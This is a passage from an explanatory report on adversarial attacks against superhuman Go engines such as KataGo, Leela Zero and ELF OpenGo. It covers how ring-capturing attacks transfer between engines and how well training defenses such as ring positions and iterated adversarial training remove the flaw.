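The researchers also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, in a position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, on average over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the intact ring correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance. The same edit changed KataGo's evaluation in the tests described earlier, so both engines' errors depend on the closed shape.

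### A network that mixes both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* argues that convolution is largely responsible and that some attention would help. Its network, ResTNet, alternates between standard blocks with two convolutions (R) and transformer blocks (T). Each point of the board is its own patch, so converting between blocks loses no positional detail.

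To choose the order of the blocks, the researchers trained several six-block networks on 9-by-9 Go, each with a million self-play games, and tested them against four older KataGo networks. RRTRRT, which repeats two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, won 60.8% of its games, compared with 54.6% for six convolutional blocks and 39.9% for six transformer blocks. A network that began with a transformer block and otherwise had mostly convolutions won 43.9%. The researchers suggest that a network should extract local patterns before it relates distant ones.

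For the full board, they used ten blocks in the order RRRTRRTRRT and compared them with ten convolutional blocks. The ring test used 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. In each game, the network took over from KataGo at a position that already contained a ring and played the adversary 30 times from there.

| | Ten convolutional blocks | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
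| Losses to the cyclic adversary, starting with a ring | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy in judging ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The error in the third row can't exceed 4, the value for a network that is always certain of the wrong answer. If a network were always certain, an error of 2.58 would mean it was wrong 64% of the time, and 1.07 would mean 27%, which is not far from the loss rates in the row above. The hybrid is only about 50 Elo points stronger in ordinary play, so general strength probably explains little of the difference.

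The comparison has three weaknesses. All the starting positions come from games the adversary played against KataGo, a convolutional engine, so they may be especially difficult for other convolutional networks. Nobody retrained the adversary against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer looked almost immune to the unmodified attacker, which won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, until they retrained the attacker. The margin of error is also wider than the published three percentage points, because the 720 games share only 24 starting positions.

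The full-board convolutional network lost most of its games from ring positions even though it wasn't trained on self-play, a result the paper doesn't emphasise. To save computation, the researchers trained both full-board networks on a million games by strong human players instead. The convolutional network is small, and starting with a ring already on the board makes the attacker's task easier, so this is not the same as KataGo's collapse from an empty board. But it suggests that a network can misjudge rings without ever having played itself. Vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

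### What the transformer result rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability, but their experiment shows only that the vulnerability can occur without it. Convolution may still make the flaw worse, as the hybrid's results and the control network's early vulnerability suggest.

A broader version of Wu's shortcut explanation also remains possible. He attributed the double-counting of liberties to the way convolutions pass information between neighbouring points. A transformer is not restricted to neighbouring points, but it can learn to rely on them and could make the same error. It could also learn a different rule that fails on the same positions, such as treating a large group as safe because it lies in an area its owner dominates. Nobody has looked inside the transformer to see which it learned.

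The network may also have been too small or too briefly trained. The small-board tests suggest that a few more layers would not help, but Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They trained another network of the same size on games by KataGo's stronger networks, and it was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger, so the original had room to improve. They found transformers less suited to Go than convolutions, since the control network slightly outplayed the 8-layer transformer despite having a fifth as many parameters.

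That last finding has not held up. In April 2026 the strongest network in KataGo's public training run was still a convolutional one, b40c768nbt, announced that month. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they made its Go analysis service significantly stronger at almost the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Attacking these networks would be a much better test than attacking a transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published such an attack.

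A good result for the new networks would also be hard to interpret, because KataGo's self-play now includes ring positions. If a network trained on that data resisted rings, the reason might be the data rather than the architecture. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast, Wu says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

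### How self-play can keep a mistake alive

With convolution no longer a requirement, Tseng and colleagues name the self-play process as a likely remaining candidate, though they allow that the weakness may belong to deep learning more generally. Playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. For rings, the process could work like this:

1. The network rates a ring as safe, whichever colour it is playing.
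2. The opponent's search uses the same ratings, so it spends little time on moves that would surround the ring and usually plays elsewhere.
3. The ring survives, and its owner often wins.
4. Training treats that win as evidence that the positions with the ring were good for its owner.

Self-play can therefore produce misleading data even when rings do occur. The ring's owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it, so the game's result doesn't reveal either mistake.

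Self-play would rarely discover how to capture a ring by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the capture takes five moves that KataGo would each play only 1% of the time, and that every game offers ten opportunities to begin. The chance per opportunity is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over 57 million games, the expected number of captures is 0.057, which means about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing any. The true chance must be higher, because many different sequences work and search can find the last few moves of a capture. But the calculation shows why the random variation in KataGo's training moves is more likely to uncover a single surprising move than a long plan whose early moves look bad.

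The transformer's loss to Ryan Li is some independent evidence that self-play is to blame. Li opened with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that early versions of KataGo also misplayed, and gained an advantage that the engine never overcame. KataGo's developers had fixed the problem in their engine by adding positions to its training by hand, and about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from such custom positions. The transformer's training included no such positions. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid the sequence. This is one game, and the opening is difficult for anyone, but the loss looks like the result of another gap that self-play left in both architectures.

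Coverage can't be the entire explanation, because newly trained attackers have also beaten networks that had seen many rings in training. Besides size, rings vary in whether they have an eye, whether their connections are solid or loose, whether the group inside is alive or dead, and whether they are racing against the inner group, an outer one or both. Six such features with two possibilities each would make 64 kinds of ring. Self-play covers a comparable variety of ordinary groups, but for rings the network would have to generalise from a few kinds to the rest, and so far it has done this badly.

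### Training against more than one opponent

Other training methods are meant to supply the opponents that self-play lacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest several without testing them in Go. One is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which keeps a population of players instead of a single current one. It records how the players do against each other and computes a mixture of them that is hard to beat. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the population, and repeats the process.

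If the population contains only KataGo, the best response includes the ring attack, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Once that attacker joins the population, a player that neglects its rings no longer does well against the mixture, so the next player added is rewarded for defending them. Ordinary self-play would never have kept the attacker, because the attacker plays badly in general.

Finding each response takes a lot of compute. Training ten attackers from scratch, each with as much compute as the original cyclic adversary, would take more compute than training KataGo's 2022 network did. The attackers in a population would also need to differ from each other, but training tends to converge on the first method that works.

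Equilibrium methods aim directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which in a two-player game like Go means a Nash equilibrium. One such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly adjusts a strategy toward the actions the player would have regretted not taking. Programs based on it have beaten professional poker players. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, approximates an equilibrium differently. Its training rewards it for staying close to a reference strategy, which stops it from endlessly adapting to its opponent's latest habits. Training also updates the reference strategy as DeepNash improves.

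Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so size alone doesn't rule out using the method behind DeepNash, a Stratego AI, for Go. But DeepNash also learns from its own games, and its neural network only approximates the equilibrium. If neither player tries to surround a ring of stones during training, the network doesn't learn what would happen, and the guarantee that could make up for this holds only for an exact equilibrium.

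## Transfer of the attack to other Go engines

Tseng and colleagues built the transformer engine themselves to attack it. Other strong Go engines come from teams that had no part in the research, and they provide a direct test of the claim that only KataGo has the flaw.

The commenter who made and later retracted that claim, under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, had taken the adversary's poor results against Leela Zero as a sign of "one particular AI having issues". A low win rate doesn't show that a program lacks the flaw, because an attack can also fail if it doesn't bring the program into positions where the flaw matters. The inference is still a natural one, since an attack that wins 97% of its games against KataGo ought to trouble any program with the same flaw.

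After withdrawing the claim, the commenter regretted not having thought of image classifiers. Attacks on one image classifier often work on others, which suggests that networks tend to fail in the same ways unless developers train them against attacks.

### The unchanged adversary against two engines

Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer, in which the adversary plays a new opponent without any further training. They used the same fully trained adversary as against KataGo, again with 600 visits per move. Their paper and *Transfer*, a page on the team's website, give the settings and results:

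| | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Network | final (February 2021) | final |
| Search per move | up to 40,000 visits | 80,000 rollouts (roughly, visits) |
| Games | 132 | 142 |
| Adversary's wins | 8 (6.1%) | 5 (3.5%) |
| 95% confidence interval | about 3% to 12% | about 1% to 8% |

Both engines are probably superhuman at these settings. ELF OpenGo beat top-30 professionals with the same amount of search and a weaker network, and each engine won most of its games against KataGo's Latest network at 128 visits. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that Leela Zero is more vulnerable. The tests date from 2023 or earlier, but they used each engine's final network, so newer training hasn't made them outdated as it has the early KataGo results.

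According to Tony Wang, the adversary won these games in the same way, by capturing rings. *Transfer* lists two wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 points as Black and 367.5 as White. These are the largest margins possible, since the board has 361 points and White gets 6.5 extra, so Leela Zero owned nothing at the end of either game. The researchers had switched off resignation, and the games lasted 625 and 778 moves, so much of the margin probably built up after the outcome was clear.

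The page also lists six games that the adversary lost, by margins of 21.5 to 52.5 points. These margins are much smaller than in its sample losses to KataGo, but they don't show that the adversary played well, because programs of this type often play slack moves when they are far ahead.

### What a 3.5% win rate implies

Even the best human players almost never beat these engines. To show how unusual a few wins are, Tony Wang converted the lower of the two win rates into a rating. If a player wins a fraction p of games against an opponent rated R, the player's implied Elo rating is

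R − 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

He used 3,828 for R, the rating of the world's top player at the time. With p = 0.035, the fraction (1 − p) / p is 27.6 and its logarithm is 1.44, so the result is

3,828 − 576 = 3,252

Wang gave a figure of about 3,245, which would place a player among the world's top 250. This is an underestimate, because ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that ELF OpenGo's final network is rated at least 4,395 at 80,000 rollouts. Using 4,395 as ELF OpenGo's rating gives the adversary a rating of about 3,820, nearly level with the best human. Even if the adversary's win rate were 1%, close to the bottom of the confidence interval, its rating would be about 3,600.

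Yet Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the same adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games shown on the *Human games* page of the team's website. The rating of 3,252 therefore can't be a measure of the adversary's skill.

The implied rating is better understood as the strength an ordinary player would need to win as many games against ELF OpenGo as the adversary did. A weak professional, rated about 2,740, should beat an engine rated 4,395 roughly once in 14,000 games, or about 0.01 times in 142 games. The adversary plays far worse than that professional but won five of its 142 games, so nearly all of its success must come from a defect in the engine's play. The implied rating measures the size of that defect and may understate it, because an attack better fitted to ELF OpenGo might win more often.

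The 3.5% success rate is still low. ELF OpenGo won 137 of the 142 games, and that is the relevant figure for judging how dangerous an unmodified attack is to a new engine. But the five losses can't be explained if only KataGo has the flaw.

### Why the attack loses force

Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so its plans depended on moves a different engine might not choose. Tony Wang said modelling the new opponents accurately would have taken a lot of extra software engineering, and he was not sure it would have helped.

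In the earlier example of a trap, Adversarial MCTS valued the move at 88.4% because KataGo's network would find the right answer only 10% of the time. If Leela Zero would find it 60% of the time, the move is really worth

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 2% = 40.4%

but the adversary still values it at 88.4% and may choose it over a better move.

Such errors build up over a long game. Suppose, hypothetically, that the attack succeeds only if the opponent ignores the ring at ten separate moments. An opponent that ignores it 95% of the time at each moment will lose about 60% of its games, while one that ignores it 75% of the time will lose about 6%. Two engines could be equally wrong about the safety of the finished ring and still have very different records against this adversary.

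An experienced Go player gave a similar explanation in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The player thought all the neural-network engines of the time made the same huge misjudgments in the final positions, but differed in how they chose among moves that looked about equally good. The player also thought the adversary had learned the habits of the few networks it trained against, so its plan could include many points where an opponent might spoil it by accident, as long as those networks didn't play the spoiling moves.

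The commenter added that the adversary often blundered even after reaching a winning position, sometimes several times in one game. KataGo rarely punished these blunders, so training didn't correct them. A different engine might happen to play the refutation without detecting that its ring was in danger.

The same commenter says that human attackers usually block every escape once they are winning, which should transfer better. Kellin Pelrine's results fit that view. Besides beating Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, he won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*. This result isn't directly comparable with the adversary's 6.1% win rate, because Leela Zero searched far less in those nine games and Pelrine is a much better player than the adversary. But it shows that the ring attack can beat Leela Zero more often than the adversary did.

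Transfer was uneven even among versions of KataGo. The cyclic adversary that beat Latest also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack that worked on that early network did not transfer well to the two later ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that different versions have vulnerabilities of their own. This lends some support to the view that the exploits are narrow artifacts, since an attack fits the networks it trained against and may partly exploit flaws peculiar to them.

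Retraining the adversary against the new engine would show how much of the poor transfer comes from its having been trained against a different one. Against the transformer, retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer searched far more in the second test. David Wu thought that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently too, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

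### Rings placed on the board by hand

Researchers can also set up a ring on the board and look at how an engine evaluates it. This avoids the difficulty of steering an unfamiliar opponent into the right position.

Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, on the forum Life in 19x19, that he had tried ring positions on other engines in 2020 or 2021, when he first learned of the weakness. He was responding to someone who asked whether the problem was particular to KataGo. He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, another open-source replication of AlphaZero, and all of them made the same misjudgments as KataGo. On LessWrong he described the errors as massive.

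The date makes the tests more convincing, because Wu can't have picked positions where the adversary was known to win. But he didn't publish the positions or say how many there were. He also looked at the networks' move probabilities and estimated winning chances, which a long search might have corrected.

RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know that the engines had learned a wrong general rule, when nobody had reverse-engineered the networks. Wu agreed that this was "not proven". He pointed to his experiments with edited positions, and to small networks he had trained years earlier with too few layers to carry information across the board. In those networks, the effect of an eye faded with distance, so they no longer rated faraway stones of the same group as definitely alive. This is some evidence for his explanation. The objection doesn't affect the observation that engines misjudge rings,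 which anyone can see without knowing the cause.

The first evidence that the attack might work on Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese engines whose code is not public, was a Bilibili video showing ring positions that both engines and KataGo misjudged. Tony Wang had not confirmed the misjudgments when he cited the video, and he cautioned that an attacker might not be able to reach such positions from an empty board. He still thought the misjudgments were a bad sign for both engines, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudged rings and had lost real games to the attack.

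By July 2023, Wang and colleagues had reported that people had independently used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. They gave no number of games, search settings or win rates, so these reports show that the attack can work but not how often. Their list does not include Golaxy, which *Vision transformer* later named among the engines on which cyclic attacks work, but without giving any games.

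| Engine | Unchanged adversary | Ring test positions | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | won 8 of 132 | misjudged | Pelrine won 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits; others report success |
| ELF OpenGo | won 5 of 142 | misjudged | reported success |
| FineArt | no reported test | misjudged in a video | reported success |
| Sai | no reported test | no reported test | reported success |
| Golaxy | no reported test | misjudged in a video | no specific games reported |
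| MiniGo | no reported test | misjudged | no reported attempt |

Three kinds of evidence, two of which include counts, make a strong case that Leela Zero is vulnerable to the attack. The evidence for ELF OpenGo is nearly as clear. The only evidence for MiniGo is Wu's recollection, and Golaxy's vulnerability is supported by little more than a video.

FineArt is also relevant to the objection about gray-box access, because people apparently beat this closed engine with an attack that researchers had found by studying an open one. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could do this deliberately by learning an exploit on an open-source system and then using it on a private one.

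### Six engines with one recipe

A skeptic who concedes that the exploit isn't specific to KataGo can still argue that it is specific to KataGo's family of engines. The engines in the table all combine, or probably combine, a convolutional network, tree search and self-play, as AlphaZero does. ELF OpenGo's developers described it as a reimplementation of AlphaZero. Leela Zero's creator co-wrote the paper on Sai. Golaxy and FineArt are closed, but Tseng and colleagues think they probably use the same design.

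Tseng and colleagues argue from the similarity that the engines misjudge rings because of a common cause. If each of the six engines had an independent 30% chance of developing the flaw, the chance that all of them would have it is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400, so a shared cause is much more likely.

But the same reasoning reduces what the six results can establish about AI in general. If one recipe causes the flaw, the second engine built to it adds little to what the first revealed about other recipes. Statisticians have a formula for this situation. The effective number of independent observations among n correlated ones is

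n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where r is the average correlation between them. For six engines, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.7 observations and one of 0.9 gives 1.1. Nobody has measured r for Go engines, and six cases would be too few to do it. Still, for a question about AI systems of all kinds, six engines with nearly the same design should count as little more than one.

The transfer results are stronger evidence on whether the flaw is specific to KataGo. The engines have different code and were trained separately, so a programming error or an unlucky training run can't easily explain failures in all of them. KataGo's extra prediction tasks can't be necessary for the flaw, since ELF OpenGo lacks them and also loses ring-shaped groups.

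Another skeptic, the commenter who called the flaw "just a feature of katago", allowed that success against implementations of AlphaGo, DeepMind's original Go program, would be a reason to say that no Go AI is superhuman. The results come close to meeting that condition, because the attack beat ELF OpenGo, an open implementation of AlphaGo's successor. AlphaGo itself is not available for testing.

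The attack is therefore not specific to one engine, but it may still be specific to one family of engines, which is hard to test within Go. The transformer is a different type of network, but it too learned by self-play and chose its moves by tree search. Programs that predate AlphaZero, such as GnuGo and Pachi, are no use for the comparison because they were never superhuman. Wang and colleagues rate the version of Pachi they assessed at about the level of a 2-dan amateur. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend trying the attack on strong AI systems in other games and settings.

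## Whether defenses remove the flaw

Developers have fixed several serious blind spots in Go programs before, so a skeptic can expect training to remove this flaw too, even though the ring attack works on a whole family of engines. KataGo has trained on ring positions since December 2022, and researchers have attacked several of the improved versions.

### Blind spots that developers closed

KataGo's developers dealt with ladders by writing a routine that marks where one may occur, so the network no longer has to compute the whole sequence. Extra training positions fixed the Flying Dagger opening, and a ban on early passes stopped the pass attack.

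These repairs seem to have held. Later adversaries could have used ladders or the Flying Dagger against KataGo, but no published attack wins that way. This is fairly weak evidence, because an adversary tends to settle on the first method that works.

All three repairs were possible because a person could describe each dangerous situation almost completely. A short program can follow a ladder, the Flying Dagger always starts from the same corner position, and the pass attack depends on a single type of move. But rings differ in size, location, connections and contents, so any list of examples leaves some out.

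### How to tell whether a flaw is gone

Stopping an old attack proves little, so the meaningful test of a defense is an adaptive attack, which researchers train or retrain against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for judging the result.

Under the first, a program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently rescue it by taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer. The person therefore doesn't have to guess when the program is about to fail.

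The second standard measures the cost of an attack. For a program π and a win rate w, it is

C(π, w) = the least training compute that any method needs to produce an adversary that beats π in at least a fraction w of games

C is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a fraction w of its games against the victim, π, without using more computation per move than π does. For w = 0.5, C can't exceed the compute used to train π, because a second copy of π would win half the games. An attack that takes 10% of π's training compute therefore needs a tenth of the compute required to build an equal opponent. Experiments can only set an upper limit on C, since someone may later find an attack that needs less compute.

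The third standard is how quickly extra search corrects the program's mistakes. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues fix the search of one copy of the program and measure how much more search another copy needs to beat it. The program fails this standard if it needs a larger increase in search to beat an adversary than to beat its own copy.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo can learn about rings by starting some of its self-play games from positions that already contain one, which makes those games more likely to include an attack on it. KataGo's public training run does this with hand-written positions, at first based only on the original adversary's strategy. Wu later added other kinds of ring that online players had found, and the share of games started from these positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

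According to Tseng and colleagues, the original adversary's win rate fell dramatically only after several hundred million training steps, but the December 2023 network never lost to it. Wu did not claim a complete fix, and titled a 2023 Reddit post "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

The researchers then attacked three of the networks that had trained on rings. The table starts with the original attack on Latest, for comparison. "New training" is the compute used for the attack itself, and the last column adds the compute used for the earlier adversaries it started from.

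| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | New training (V100 GPU-days) | Total, as share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Latest) | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| December 2023 | same attack | 65,536 | 27% | none | 13% |
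| December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% | about 1,700 | 6% |
| May 2024 | larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| May 2024 | same attack | 65,536 | 56% | none | 9% |

Wang and colleagues reported 14% for the adversary in the first row. The table gives 10% because Tseng and colleagues have a higher estimate of the compute used to train Latest.

By December 2023, KataGo had generated 3.3 times as much data since the ring training began as it had by May. The attack on the December network always built nearly the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training had blocked other versions of the attack and forced the adversary to specialise.

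In February 2024, Wu added positions from the ring and gift attacks to KataGo's training. Both attacks then lost most of their effectiveness, and faster than the original attack had. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

The team took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and retrained it against the May 2024 one. After 293 GPU-days, it was winning with larger, oblong rings. It was still improving when the team stopped training, because games against a victim with more search now took a lot of compute.

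### Did the attacks become harder?

Training on positions with rings of stones gave KataGo some protection. The earlier network, Latest, lost 72% of its games even at ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536, about 150 times less search. Wang and colleagues found that retraining an attack against a defended network took more compute per percentage point of win rate than attacking an undefended one. They thought that with much more such training, attacks on KataGo might require too much compute to be practical.

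The new training needed for an attack fell from 1,098 GPU-days for the December 2023 network to 293 for the May 2024 one, even though the later network had trained on more rings. Tseng and colleagues think the December attack took longer because it followed a lengthy training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow method that was hard to improve. They don't conclude that the later network was easier to attack. At 65,536 visits, the attack designed for the May network also won 35% of games against the December network, compared with 27% for the attack designed for the December network. The training needed for any one attack therefore depends partly on luck.

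Comparing attacks with KataGo's total compute also makes the attackers look more efficient than they were, because nearly all of KataGo's training went into ordinary Go. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network before ring training and the May 2024 network. If 0.3% of games started from ring positions throughout, about 55 of those GPU-days went to ring positions, while the three ring attacks took more than 2,500 GPU-days of new training. A developer who cared mainly about robustness could have devoted far more compute to defense.

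A person could still use these attacks, with varying success. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the attack designed for it. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also captured valuable stones nearby, which was another reason for KataGo to predict the move. He found it much easier to win with larger rings, and beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

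KataGo also falls short of human robustness. In each of the ring attacks, an amateur who took over from KataGo in time could capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can make the right defensive decisions practically every time.

### The gift attack

The researchers found the gift attack by training an early version of the original adversary against the December 2023 network. That version was the first that could beat Latest without search, and it had not yet fully developed the ring attack.

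The attack depends on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In the simplified example below, the lower row is on the edge of the board. X is KataGo, playing Black, and O is the adversary, playing White. White's group already has one eye elsewhere and dies unless it makes a second one here.

```
1. Before     2. Black      3. White      4. Black would
              adds a stone  captures two  capture one

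O O O X X     O O O X X     O O O X X     O O O X X
O . X . X     O X X . X     O . . O X     O . X . X
```

Black has no reason to add the stone in the second diagram. It turns one black stone into two that share a single liberty, and White captures both. Black can't immediately take back the white stone that made the capture, because that would produce the fourth diagram, which is identical to the first, and the superko rule forbids this. Black has to play elsewhere, and White fills the point where Black wanted to play. The empty point at the left is then a second eye, so the group that was dead is now alive.

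The first and last diagrams show the same stones, but they are three moves apart, so it is the other player's turn. Some rule sets forbid a repetition only if the same player is to move, and they would normally allow Black to recapture. Still, KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Even if the recapture were legal, the gift would gain KataGo nothing.

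In one game on the researchers' website, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it started giving away pairs of stones, at first harmlessly. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for a dead group at the top of the board, which meant that giving away another pair there would be disastrous. KataGo did so at move 344. It made the same mistake with a group on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points, a much smaller margin than in a typical ring game.

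Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. But the gift adversary wins no games against Latest, even when Latest uses only four visits per move, so it had probably specialised in steering the December 2023 network into these positions.

The attack stops working when KataGo searches deeply. It works only if KataGo looks far enough ahead to favor taking the gift, but not the few moves further that would show the dead group coming to life. Pelrine made the attack work when KataGo did no search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

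### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also tested a more intensive defense, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns improving. Unlike the training with hand-written positions, this method needs no Go expert to choose examples. It started with Latest and the original ring adversary, and each round had two steps:

1. KataGo trained until it did about as well as it could against the current adversary. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.
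2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

KataGo learned each defense quickly. In the first round, its results stopped improving after 14 GPU-days of training, although the adversary it was learning to beat had taken 2,223. The defense steps took 8 to 85 GPU-days each, and the attack steps took 238 to 1,195. Over nine rounds, the attack steps used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for defense.

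Each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. With 256 visits, it won more than 95% of its games against the latest of them, but rarely all. Each new adversary then found another way to win with rings. The first put a small living group inside a ring that had an eye, and the second used a very large inner group. In rounds four to six, the adversary first claimed territory, then let KataGo invade and cut off the future inner group. The last adversary used a small diamond. Anyone who can defend against one of these attacks can defend against all of them, but training KataGo against one attack protected it poorly against the next.

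The researchers tested the final version of KataGo against the adversary from the ninth round and two others that had never played the intermediate versions. Sample games are on the *Iterated adversarial training* page of their website.

| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Total compute, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | previous rounds | not reported | 59% | 42% | 26% |
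| Atari attack | early version of the original adversary | 81% | 4% | not reported | 5% |
| Stalling attack | original ring adversary | 91% | 5% | not reported | 9% |

The atari attack is named after stones in atari, which the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari around a ring of KataGo's stones held together by bamboo joints, then threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the adversary's stones, but it connects the joint instead. This fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring.

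In the stalling attack, the adversary passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, the attack works only because a setting stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning immediately on White's compensation points. The result for Black therefore depends on a technicality, although the adversary still wins by capturing a ring of stones.

The adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, so they might have won because they searched more. To check this, the researchers reduced the adversaries' search in the atari, stalling and gift attacks. With 64 visits per move, the three still won 55% to 91% of their games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%.

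These results can be read as showing that the defense nearly worked. The two separately trained adversaries almost never won at 4,096 visits, and the ninth-round adversary needed a long series of predecessors to do better. A real attacker could not normally practise on every intermediate version of a program. On this view, the final KataGo was hard to exploit except at low search.

The ninth-round adversary shows that the final KataGo can be beaten at 65,536 visits, and someone else might find a way to do it more directly. The researchers stopped training the atari adversary when it had used only about 5% as much compute as KataGo. Its progress had slowed, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly became effective against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

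Failed attacks in the earlier rounds also made some versions of KataGo look more robust than they were. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did badly once KataGo used 16 visits or more, probably because they had got stuck on mediocre methods. The ninth-round adversary later beat all of those versions, even when they used deep search.

The defense weakened KataGo somewhat. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games to Latest, a gap of about 107 Elo points. It was still far stronger than any human, so this loss of strength would be reasonable if it made the program impossible to exploit. The loss is harder to justify because an adversary that plays Go badly still beats the final version in 42% of games.

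More rounds might help, but the average attack step took about 570 GPU-days. If 64 kinds of ring each needed a separate round, the attacks alone would take about 36,000 GPU-days, more than it took to train Latest. The actual figure could be lower, because learning one kind of ring should help with others, or higher, because adversaries may return to kinds that KataGo has already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute.

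Another suggested defense is to let the victim keep learning while it is under attack. This would use the defender's main advantage, which is that fixing a known attack takes little compute. Nobody has tested it on these attacks, and a program that learned from its opponents might pick up new mistakes from them. The program would also have to lose, or at least notice the attack, before it could learn the defense.

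### One flaw or a series of flaws

Every attack that works well against a KataGo network using deep search captures a ring of stones. The pass attack and gift attack stop working well when KataGo searches more. This supports the skeptical view that KataGo has one serious flaw, which researchers keep rediscovering.

Attacks that carry over between networks give this view some support. The ninth-round adversary never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had learned about rings from hand-written positions, but it still won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two different defenses apparently left some of the same errors. The overlap is incomplete, though. The ring adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of its games against the nine-round KataGo, and the atari adversary won only 4% against the December network at 256 visits.

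Another reason mostly ring attacks survive deep search is that search corrects mistakes whose consequences appear within a few moves, leaving only those with distant consequences. KataGo may have many shallow flaws, like the one the gift attack exploits, and few deep ones, like the one ring attacks exploit. If so, how serious the shallow flaws are depends on how much search users can run.

A single flaw can still be very hard to remove. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared the training against rings to squeezing a balloon, because it seemed only to move the vulnerability somewhere else. The later experiments fit this description fairly well. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, so attackers had to find new ones, although they also won less often.

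The patches tried up to May 2024 did not remove the flaw, but other patches might. If 55 GPU-days of training on hand-made examples produced this much improvement, a developer who used a hundred times as much compute on varied examples might achieve much more.

### Did the starting points steer the search?

Most of the later adversaries started training from one that already won with rings. Except for the gift attack, the attacks on KataGo's May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 networks all descend from the original ring adversary, as do the nine-round adversaries and the stalling attack. Training is more likely to find a small change that makes a known method work again than a different method that takes a long search, so this starting point may make rings look more dominant than they are.

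Only the gift and atari adversaries started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use the ring attack. One found an exploit without a ring, and the other ended up using rings. This starting point was not neutral, because the early version already lured KataGo into building large groups with few liberties. The atari adversary may have inherited that tactic, and Tseng and colleagues note that its attack still resembles the early version's play.

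Two runs are too few to establish how common other flaws are, but they make it doubtful that rings are the only one. However, the original adversary started from random weights and still found rings, so the researchers' choice of starting point did not create the ring problem.

Differences in starting point may also explain why only some attacks survive deep search. The gift and atari adversaries both started from an adversary that had barely learned to beat KataGo without search, and both fail when KataGo searches deeply. Those that started from adversaries already effective against deep search mostly did better, although the stalling attack started from a strong adversary and still failed at 4,096 visits.

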